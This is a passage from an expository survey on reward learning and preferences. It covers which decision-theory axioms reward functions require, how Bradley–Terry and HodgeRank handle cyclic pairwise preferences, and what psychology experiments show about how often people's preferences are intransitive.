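Colaço Carr and colleagues give two kinds of preferences that have optimal policies but no reward. In the tie-breaking example, a second average matters only when the first is tied. For instance, the courier's owner might first minimise the chance of loss and then maximise the chance of early delivery. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. A certain late delivery is worse than a certain early one but better than any gamble with some chance of loss, so no gamble between early delivery and loss is exactly as good as a late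 delivery. Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't reproduce these preferences, because it would still define a utility.

Their other example involves an unacceptable event. A lottery with no risk of the event scores its average utility, and any other lottery scores $\beta e^{q}$, where $q$ is the probability of the event. The paper requires $\beta$ to be lower than every trajectory's utility, but it must also be negative, or a higher risk would give a higher score. With $\beta = -1$, a 10% risk of losing the parcel scores about −1.11, however quickly the parcel arrives otherwise. The owner prefers early delivery to late delivery, but is indifferent between them when each carries a 10% risk of loss. This violates independence but not consistency, so optimal policies exist.

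Shakerinava and colleagues show that when preferences violate only continuity, one outcome can be "infinitely bad", meaning that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other consideration. Two numbers per lottery represent such preferences: the probability of avoiding that outcome, and an average utility that matters only when those probabilities are equal. In a finite environment with suitable discounting, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards.

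### Do the axioms exclude reasonable goals?

Skalse and Abate count a task as expressed only if a reward function ranks all policies correctly, not just the best one. Most multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks fail this test. The table shows which axioms such tasks violate and whether they still guarantee that some policy is optimal after every history.

| Goal | Axioms it violates | Optimal policy guaranteed? |
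|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average square root of total reward | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Minimise one risk, then use speed to break ties | Continuity | Yes |
| Maximise average reward minus a variance penalty | Independence | No |
| Maximise speed with at most a 10% risk of loss | Independence and continuity | No |
| Make the worst-served objective as good as possible | Independence | No |

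The first row shows that risk aversion doesn't have to conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. A square-root utility gives this preference, since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and half of $\sqrt{11}$ is about 1.66. The preference satisfies the four axioms because the agent is maximising its average utility. But an agent with the same utility that has already earned 100 would take the gamble, because $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ is less than the average of $\sqrt{111}$ and $\sqrt{100}$, about 10.27. The right choice depends on past earnings, so a Markov reward works only if the state records them.

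Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If two Markov rewards with the same fixed discount of at least 0.5 rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other (Theorem 2). Changing the reward function therefore can't turn the return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities, except in some environments where many of these sequences are impossible.

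The result also depends on the fixed discount. The formula for memoryless preferences exactly reproduces the risk-averse utility $1 - 2^{-G}$, where $G$ is the undiscounted total reward, if each step that originally earned $x$ instead has a reward of $1 - 2^{-x}$ and a multiplier of $2^{-x}$. For example, two steps that each originally earned 1 give $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which equals $1 - 2^{-2}$.

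*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) finds the smallest memory that lets an agent with history-dependent preferences evaluate plans one step at a time, for a broad class of dynamically consistent preferences. The method merges two histories if they end in the same state, each future plan is as good after one as after the other, and this remains true whenever the same step extends both. For the square-root agent, the memory consists of the earnings so far.

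Memory does not solve the problem of the variance penalty. Bowling and colleagues attribute that example to a violation of their fifth axiom and suggest adding information to the state. This lets a reward make the plan chosen at the start optimal, but the reward can't reproduce the preferences behind the plan, because they also violate independence. With the penalty used above, a guaranteed total of 2 is better than a guaranteed total of 1. Mixing each equally with a guaranteed total of 1 reverses the order, because the mixture of 1 and 2 scores only 0.75, while the mixture of 1 and 1 still scores 1.

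For tasks with several objectives, Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express the task only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does so (Theorem 1). This excludes strict priorities, limits on one objective and maximising the worst-served objective, except in special cases where one objective decides everything. A limit on risk can also violate independence. If the owner accepts at most a 10% risk of loss, a route with a 20% risk is worse than a late delivery. But taking the risky route half the time and delivering late otherwise has a 10% risk, so it is better than always delivering late. Shakerinava and colleagues note that agents with such constraints may have to randomise.

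Modal tasks are different because they need not violate any axiom in a fixed environment. The same trajectory may be acceptable in one environment and unacceptable in another, because whether an agent can still return to the start depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the modal requirement makes no real difference (Theorem 3). They consider an environment-specific reward unsatisfactory because the designer would have to work out in advance which states allow a return. Bowling and colleagues exclude modal tasks by defining goals without reference to the environment.

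The best argument for the independence axiom is that violating it creates conflict between an agent's earlier and later choices. An agent with a variance penalty makes a plan that it will later want to abandon, even though it learns nothing unexpected. But this matters less if the designer evaluates the policy once, before deployment, and the agent then follows it without reconsidering.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised a well-known objection to independence, based on fairness. Suppose two customers need the same parcel equally. Giving it to either is equally good, so independence implies that tossing a coin to decide is no better. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and preferring it for that reason violates independence. One reply is to count "the courier decided by a fair toss" as part of the trajectory, which removes the violation. However, if we can always add such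 details to the outcomes, hardly any choice can violate independence.

People also violate independence when fairness is not involved. In a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of 95 people preferred a hypothetical 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Someone who satisfies independence would make the same choice both times. Bowling and colleagues respond to such findings by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. That defence is weaker in preference learning, where people's answers are the only evidence of their goals. If annotators compare only trajectories, not lotteries, their labels can't reveal a violation of independence or continuity.

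Giving up continuity does less harm, because optimal policies still exist without it. But an owner who considers loss infinitely bad must accept any delay to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. In a known environment, a large finite penalty can lead to the same choices. For example, if speed is worth between 0 and 1 and the risks of any two plans are either equal or differ by at least 0.001, the safer plan always ranks higher when the penalty for losing the parcel is above 1,000.

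Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proposes limiting the independence axiom to chance events outside the agent's control. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for acting randomly, which violates the axiom. With a typical setting of this bonus, a choice between two actions worth 1 each has a value of about 1.69, while a coin toss between the same two outcomes has a value of 1. Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose. Under further assumptions about how that value relates to the probability of each action, the standard formula for random choice in reinforcement learning is the only one possible. Pitis acknowledges that one of these assumptions is strong. Under the proposal, two policies can differ in value even if they produce the same lottery over trajectories, so preferences between lotteries no longer determine which policy is best.

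## What is lost when preferences are not transitive?

An optimal policy can exist when preferences violate continuity or full independence, but the proof of Colaço Carr and colleagues still requires them to be transitive. Three trajectories are enough to show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose annotators compare them many times, and

- trajectory 1 beats trajectory 2 with probability 0.6,
- trajectory 2 beats trajectory 3 with probability 0.7,
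- trajectory 3 beats trajectory 1 with probability 0.8.

If we treat the majority answer as the preference, 1 is better than 2, 2 is better than 3, and 3 is better than 1. These rates could come from one inconsistent person or from a group that disagrees, and the consequences below are the same either way.

No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would need $u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1)$. No reward function can represent them either, because even a reward that depends on the whole history gives each trajectory a single return. Adding memory to the state therefore doesn't help here, although it does allow rankings that Markov rewards cannot express.

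### Choosing, sorting and planning

None of the three trajectories is best, because each loses to another. An agent that keeps switching to a preferred trajectory would cycle from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 forever.

A knock-out contest does end, but its winner depends on the order of the comparisons. The trajectory that sits out the first comparison always wins if the majority decides each one:

| First comparison | Winner by majority | Chance that this trajectory wins if one answer decides each comparison |
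|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 2 against 3 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 against 1 | 2 | 0.64 |

When a single answer decides each comparison, trajectory 1 wins 48% of the time if it is left out of the first comparison and 12% of the time otherwise. Whoever sets the order of comparisons therefore strongly influences the result.

Sorting also no longer saves questions. Without transitivity, no answer implies any other, so learning all the preferences among 100 trajectories takes 4,950 questions instead of the 573 that were enough for merge sort.

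Backward induction, which Xu and colleagues' algorithm relies on, has a similar problem. If the agent can choose among all three trajectories in a late state, there is no best action to pass back to earlier steps.

If only two of the trajectories are available there, backward induction gives an answer, but the answer depends on the layout of the choices. Suppose the agent can take trajectory 3 now or choose between 1 and 2 later. It would later choose 1, and 3 beats 1, so it takes 3 now, even though trajectory 2 was also available and beats 3. If the agent could instead take 1 now or choose between 2 and 3 later, it would take 1 by the same reasoning.

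### What Bradley–Terry makes of the cycle

Suppose annotators compare each pair equally often and we fit a Bradley–Terry model with one score $r_i$ per trajectory. The likelihood is highest when, for every trajectory $i$, the predicted wins equal the actual wins:

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the observed rate at which $i$ beats $j$. Trajectory 1 has a total of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, trajectory 2 has 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and trajectory 3 has 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. A higher score means more predicted wins, so 2 and 3 must have the same score. Trajectory 1 then has the same predicted rate against both, which has to be 0.4. This puts its score $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ below theirs.

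| Comparison | Observed rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 beats 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 beats 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All three predictions are too low by 0.2. The model gets the first preference backwards and predicts a tie for the second. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.680, barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5. A model that predicted the true rates would have a loss of 0.595.

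More data would measure the three rates more precisely, but the gap of 0.085 would remain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves a general lower bound on this excess loss that depends on the cycles in the true preference rates. More data would not settle the order of 2 and 3 either, because they would rarely tie exactly in a finite sample, and chance would decide which ranked higher.

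*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with unlimited data and uniformly sampled pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank options by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The Bradley–Terry and Borda rankings can differ when annotators compare some pairs more often than others.

In the example, unequal sampling can put any of the trajectories first. If nobody compares 3 with 1, the model ranks them 1, 2, 3. If the missing comparison is between 1 and 2, the ranking is 2, 3, 1, and if it is between 2 and 3, the ranking is 3, 1, 2. In each case the model perfectly fits the preference rates for the two remaining pairs, so the training loss does not reveal the intransitivity.

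A reward model may also miss a cycle because it cannot distinguish some of the options. Dong and colleagues divide the excess loss into an embedding loss, which comes from merging different options, and an agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences into one score. If a model cannot distinguish trajectories 2 and 3, trajectory 1 wins 40% of its comparisons with the merged pair in the model's data, so the model predicts the same rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as before. The excess loss is still 0.085, but all of it is now embedding loss, because the merged data contain no cycle.

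Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations can make reward models worse. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. But their theory gives lower bounds for the two parts of the loss and does not show that the best achievable total gets worse. If a richer representation preserves every distinction in a coarser one, a reward built on it can match any reward built on the coarser one, so any increase in the total must come from imperfect fitting.

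### Separating the ranking from the circular part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, now called HodgeRank, that splits pairwise data into a part that scores can explain and a circular remainder. The method can use several measures of preference strength, including the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which in the Bradley–Terry model equals the difference between two scores.

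Differences between scores always cancel around a loop, since $(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 0$. In the example, the three log-odds add up to 2.64. HodgeRank chooses scores by least squares, which for three trajectories spreads this sum equally over the three comparisons:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
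| 2 over 3 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| 3 over 1 | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

When every pair has been compared equally often, a trajectory's score is its average log-odds against all the trajectories, including a zero for itself. The scores here are −0.33, 0.15 and 0.18. The circular part, which the scores leave out, accounts for 83% of the sum of the squared log-odds, so the scores capture little of these preferences. Jiang and colleagues propose reporting the size of this remainder with every ranking as a "certificate of reliability".

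The result depends somewhat on the measure. If we use win rates minus one half instead of log-odds, 2 and 3 tie, and the score differences correspond exactly to the rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 that Bradley–Terry predicted.

With more trajectories, HodgeRank also separates inconsistencies within triangles from those that appear only around longer loops. The second kind requires missing comparisons, because if every pair has a winner, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food critics who cannot agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles. Nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first, so the inconsistencies are local and the ranking is reliable for foods that are far apart in it. Computing the split takes only a least-squares regression, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest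 comparisons is NP-hard.

Preferences can have a circular part without forming a cycle. Suppose trajectory 1 beats trajectories 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, and 2 beats 3 with probability 0.9. The majority preferences give the ranking 1, 2, 3, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.2, so no scores reproduce the exact rates.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure the same kind of misfit by the best reward's largest error on any pair. In the three-trajectory cycle, that error is 0.88 on the log-odds scale. They also study two methods that train a model directly on pairwise preferences. When the misfit is small, the first training step is nearly the same as using a reward based on average preferences, and the part of the preferences that no reward can express starts to affect training at the second step.

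Researchers disagree about what the circular part represents. Jiang and colleagues argue that it can be a real feature of preferences, for instance when a person judges by several criteria. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats it mainly as noise and outliers and uses it to find unreliable answers.

### A reward model with both parts

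Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built a reward model for language models that includes both parts. It gives each response a reward $r_i$ and a vector $v_i$ of length 1, and predicts the log-odds that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

The matrix $W$ is skew-symmetric, so the second term changes sign when the two responses swap places. In two dimensions, this term is proportional to the sine of the angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. Three vectors 120 degrees apart therefore produce a perfect cycle. If the rewards are the HodgeRank scores and the sine is multiplied by about 1.02, the model reproduces the rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 exactly.

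An earlier design, the General Preference Model, has only the vector term. In two dimensions, it cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of the cycle. Each vector beats only the vectors in the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit into one half-circle. Adding a reward solves this, because the dominant response can be given a high reward. Huang and colleagues also claim that vector-only models of any fixed size fail for some cycles. But their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle in advance, and their four-dimensional construction combines a dominant response with a cycle of any length.

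They tested the design on artificial data with four responses per prompt, three in a cycle and one that beat the rest. The combined model learned to identify the dominant response faster than a four-dimensional vector-only model and reached a higher final accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which reward models mostly pick the best of four answers, its advantage was small:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best vector-only model | Best combined model |
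|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

These gains are weak evidence that the combined model captures real cycles. A task with a best answer doesn't test for cycles, and minor design changes had effects of similar size. For example, letting the vectors vary in length raised the score of a larger combined model on Llama from 70.67% to 71.25%. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors do not average to zero, as a clean split requires, so the vector term may contain part of the ranking. The size of that term therefore doesn't reliably measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

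### Telling a cycle from noise

When answers vary, transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Suppose $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least 0.5.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires $p_{ik} \ge 0.5$.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires $p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$.

A ranking needs only the weak form. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that the weak form is exactly transitivity of the majority preference. The three-trajectory cycle violates the weak form because trajectory 1 would have to beat trajectory 3 at least half the time, but does so only 20% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both forms.

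Under the strong form, counting wins recovers the ranking. If $i$ ranks above $j$, then $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every other trajectory, so it has at least as many wins in total. Under the weak form, counting wins can give a different ranking. In the earlier example, where 1 beats both others with probability 0.55 and 2 beats 3 with probability 0.9, the win probabilities sum to 1.10 for trajectory 1 and 1.35 for trajectory 2. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks 2 first, although the majority prefers 1 to 2.

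The weak form also makes the win rates hard to estimate, as *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves. The weak form allows any rate between 0.5 and 1 for each pair in the ranking, so data on one pair are of little use for estimating the size of another pair's rate.

A single answer per pair barely distinguishes a true cycle from noise. With rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, three answers form a cycle 36% of the time. With the Bradley–Terry fit's rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which involve no cycle, they still form one 24% of the time. With 100 answers per pair, the majorities would form a cycle about 97% of the time in the first case and less than 2% in the second, but most preference datasets lack repeated comparisons of the same pair.

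Most statistical tests of transitivity assume it holds and look for evidence against it, so they may find no violation simply because there is too little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes a violation and requires evidence to rule it out. For three trajectories where each higher-ranked one wins 60% of the observed comparisons, ruling out a violation at the 5% level takes about 105 comparisons per pair. With the same number per pair, 100 trajectories would need about 520,000 comparisons.

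### Is it irrational to have cyclic preferences?

The best-known argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Suppose someone has trajectory 1 but prefers 3, and pays a small fee to swap. They then pay to swap 3 for 2, and 2 for 1. They end up with trajectory 1 again, having paid three fees.

Jiang and colleagues make a similar comparison with currency trading. Exchange rates are consistent only if converting money through a loop of currencies returns the original amount. If the odds in the example were exchange rates, one trip around the loop would multiply the money by $1.5 \times 2.33 \times 4 = 14$.

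The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees the whole series of offers coming can refuse to trade. In 2020, Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz responded with a money pump that works even against people who plan ahead. The person has up to three choices:

1. Take trajectory 1 and pay a small fee, or continue.
2. Take trajectory 2, or continue.
3. Take trajectory 3, or take trajectory 1 without a fee.

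At the third choice, the person would take trajectory 3, because they prefer it to trajectory 1. At the second, they would therefore take trajectory 2, which they prefer to trajectory 3. So the first choice is effectively between trajectory 2 and trajectory 1 with a fee. If the fee is small enough, they pay it, although they could have had trajectory 1 for free by continuing twice and then choosing it.

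One response, which Edward McClennen developed in 1990, is that a rational person can plan to get trajectory 1 for free and stick to the plan. Gustafsson rejects this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), arguing that the person prefers trajectory 3 at the third choice and that an earlier plan is no reason to take something worse.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin question whether "better than" is transitive. Imagine a year of torture, followed by a series of alternatives, each with slightly milder pain that lasts far longer. Each alternative seems worse than the one before. The series ends with a barely noticeable ache that lasts for an immense time, yet many people think the ache is better than the torture. Rachels concludes that "better than" is not transitive. Temkin argues that we must give up either transitivity or other beliefs that are hard to abandon, because the considerations that matter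 may depend on which two options we compare. If they are right, a money pump shows that acting on cyclic preferences can lose money, but not that the preferences are mistaken.

John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", as it is of "taller than". Other critics argue that the intuitions are unreliable, since people are bad at imagining immense lengths of time. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

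The money pump is also a poor test of transitivity when people answer inconsistently. Suppose a trader repeats each offer until the person accepts, and the fee is too small to affect the answers. On average, the trader collects three fees for every 4.3 offers with the cyclic rates and for every 6.2 offers with the Bradley–Terry rates, even though the Bradley–Terry rates involve no cycle.

### An option that beats all the others

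There can still be a best trajectory when others form a cycle. Suppose we add trajectory 0, which beats each of the other three with probability 0.55. It is a Condorcet winner, so it wins any knock-out decided by majority, whatever the order. Backward induction can also select it at a state where all four are available and carry that choice back to earlier states.

Finding a Condorcet winner among 100 trajectories takes fewer than 200 majority comparisons. A knock-out contest takes 99, and the remaining comparisons are between its winner and the trajectories it was not compared with in the contest. They are necessary because a knock-out produces a winner even when no trajectory beats all the others.

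However, a fitted reward can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first. With a win rate of 0.55, trajectory 0 has a total of 1.65, compared with 1.55 for trajectories 2 and 3, so Bradley–Terry ranks it first. If its win rate were only 0.51, its total would be 1.53 and theirs would be 1.59, so an agent maximising the reward would choose 2 or 3. Trajectory 0 ranks first only if its win rate is above 0.525.

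Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study how many noisy comparisons it takes to find a Condorcet winner, assuming only that one exists. Telling which of two options wins more often takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the win rate and 0.5. Up to a constant factor, confirming directly that trajectory 0 beats each of the other three at a rate of 0.51 would take 30,000 comparisons. But one can also find the winner by showing that every other option loses to something. Trajectory 1 clearly loses to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 to 1, and confirming this takes only about 136 comparisons, up to the same factor, plus those needed to find these pairs.

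The algorithm of Saad and colleagues uses such comparisons without knowing in advance which ones will be informative. The cycle greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed here, but this shortcut works only if there is a winner. If there isn't, eliminating trajectories 1, 2 and 3 this way would leave trajectory 0 as the apparent winner even if it had never beaten any of them.

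## How often do real comparisons form cycles?

When people compare three things in pairs on questionnaires, a few per cent of the triples form cycles, and occasional mistakes could explain most of these. But psychologists can also design options for which some people repeatedly produce the same cycle. This evidence comes from comparisons of gambles, college applicants and personal motives, not trajectories.

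### Cycles by design

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky described a sensible rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose A, B and C score 120, 123 and 126, and A has the most experience and C the least. The employer prefers A to B and B to C, because each pair differs by only 3 points, but prefers C to A, because they differ by 6. A passenger who picks the safer of two drives unless the other is more than a minute quicker could form a cycle in the same way.

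Tversky tested whether people behave like this with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and distant ones by the chance of winning. In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard students mostly did so, and only they took part in the main experiment. Each compared all ten pairs 20 times over five weeks, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. They knew they would play some of their chosen gambles for real money.

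Six students' majority answers contained cycles, and Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five of them. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Afterwards, the students said they were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

In a second experiment, students compared college applicants by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and gave each of them five applicants whose scores suited that student's apparent threshold. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% that noisy answers from the best-fitting transitive preferences would produce.

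Neither figure measures how common cycles are in general, because Tversky chose both the people and the options to produce them. The spacing of the options also mattered. Among another 36 students, 13 showed the suspicious pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the gaps between the chances of winning were twice as large.

### Rankings that change from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a cycle in someone's majority answers need not mean that the person ever had cyclic preferences. In their example, an academic always meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she has been teaching. Her three possible places, from nearest to farthest, are:

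- on Mondays, the alumni centre, the library, the coffee shop
- on Wednesdays, the library, the coffee shop, the alumni centre
- on Fridays, the coffee shop, the alumni centre, the library.

Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her choices on any one day follow a ranking.

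Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition. Let $P_{xy}$ be the rate at which someone chooses $x$ over $y$. If every answer comes from some ranking, $x$ ranks above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ at the same time with probability at least $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1$. In all those cases $x$ also ranks above $z$, so

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

With up to five options and no ties, a mixture of rankings can produce any set of rates that satisfies these inequalities. The academic's rates just satisfy them, since $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = 1$. The rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 from the previous section violate them, since $0.6 + 0.7 - 0.2 = 1.1$. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in that cycle, and the rates add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the mixture must be cyclic preferences.

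Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of the inequalities, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of them. They then ran a similar experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected. Each student compared three sets of five gambles: Tversky's set with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees or film rentals. Each student again gave 20 answers per pair. Of the 54 sets of answers, 18 broke an inequality, but only two did so significantly, both from the same student. At the 5% level, one would expect between two and three significant violations by chance.

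This is weak evidence that cyclic preferences don't exist. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations drawn at random, but many random violations are large, and it would miss small ones more often. The model also allows a person's ranking to change between any two answers, so many patterns are compatible with transitivity.

Changing rankings are also a problem for reward learning. No single reward function can agree with all of the academic's majority answers. A reward that depends on where she has been teaching could, but to learn it, the data would have to include where she has been teaching and the reward model would have to take it as an input.

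### Evidence that some cycles are real

In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalyse Tversky's data and four later experiments with the same gambles, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, and reach a different conclusion. They tested whether transitive models could be ruled out and also compared them with models that predict cycles. In their most successful model, people weigh the difference in the chance of winning against the difference in prizes, in a way that doesn't give each gamble a fixed value.

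This analysis covered 90 of the 116 participants, because the other 26 had left after a preliminary session. For 41 of the 90, the best-supported model predicted cycles in the majority answers. In the three experiments that had not selected people for Tversky's pattern, the share ranged from 4 of 18 in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues to 16 of 30 in an experiment by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues. The share was higher in the two that had selected for it, at 6 of 8 in Tversky's experiment and 4 of 5 in a 1977 experiment by Henry Montgomery. For 27 people, the model also violated the inequality above, and changing rankings cannot explain that violation. Only one of these people was in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues.

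People's other choices predicted who would produce cycles, which is stronger evidence against pure noise because random mistakes would not create that link. A model with majority cycles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people whose other choices showed Tversky's pattern, but for only 5 of the 31 whose other choices did not.

Response times also suggest that noise doesn't explain all cycles. People are usually slower and make more mistakes when a decision is close, so a cycle caused by noise should include at least one slow decision. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two earlier experiments with gambles, one of them Kalenscher's. They counted a decision as fast if its average time was below the person's median. Majority answers formed cycles in 20.6% of possible cases in one experiment and 15.4% in the other. All the decisions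 were fast in 54% and 90% of these cycles, respectively.

A careless answer can also be fast, so this simple count is not conclusive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter test that combines response times with choice rates and counts a preference as established only if no assumption about the noise could reverse it. They still found a substantial number of cycles. In the most common kind, people made a series of small trade-offs, such as repeatedly giving up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, and then a large trade-off in the opposite direction.

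Cycles can even be the most common pattern of answers. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) found this for some lotteries based on the same paradox as the earlier example in which policies A, B and C form a cycle. If someone compares these lotteries in pairs and always picks the one more likely to pay the larger amount, their choices will form a cycle. But *Risky decision making* (2016), which tested a different intransitive theory of choice, found few if any true cycles after allowing for errors. The results therefore depend heavily on which options people compare, and researchers who look for cycles choose options that make them likely.

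### Cycles among ordinary items

Questionnaires better show how often cycles appear when nobody has designed the options to produce them. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, people compared different motives for doing something, two at a time, and 8% of the triples were intransitive. When the same people ordered age, height and weight, 2.6% were intransitive, which gives a rough idea of how often people make errors even when a correct order exists. (The 8% is approximate because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. 252 people with 27 triples each should give 6,804 triples, but the paper reports 2,223.) In a similar study of 94 students, *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, the average rate was 4%, and about 60% of the students had no violations. Both questionnaires allowed people to call two motives equally important, so random answers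 would violate transitivity in 52% of triples (14 of the 27 possible combinations of answers).

Noise alone could produce rates like these. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking of three items and makes Bradley–Terry errors, choosing the better of two neighbouring items with probability $p$. One answer per pair then gives a cycle with probability

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

The probability of a cycle is 2% for $p = 0.9$ and 7.5% for $p = 0.8$. A cycle rate of 8% is therefore no reason to think that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

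In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to this part of the brain, which is involved in judging value, compared works of art, brands and gambles. Their choices formed cycles at an average rate of 9.9%, which was higher than the rate for healthy people. The study attributes this to less stable answers rather than intransitive preferences.

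Counting cycles can also exaggerate a small inconsistency. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 items from 0 to 101, with higher numbers better, but prefers item 0 to item 101. This single reversal creates 100 three-item cycles, one for each of the other items. If the person instead preferred item 0 to item 2, there would be only one cycle.

### Groups whose members all have rankings

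A group can have cyclic majority preferences even if no member does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as follows:

| Labeller | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person holds one of the three rankings that the academic held on different weekdays. The inequality for changing rankings also applies to groups, so if every member has a ranking, the three majorities in a cycle cannot all exceed two thirds.

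If three labellers each independently choose one of the six possible rankings of three trajectories at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. The chance is 6.9% with five labellers and approaches 8.8% as the number of labellers grows. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated this limit in 1952.

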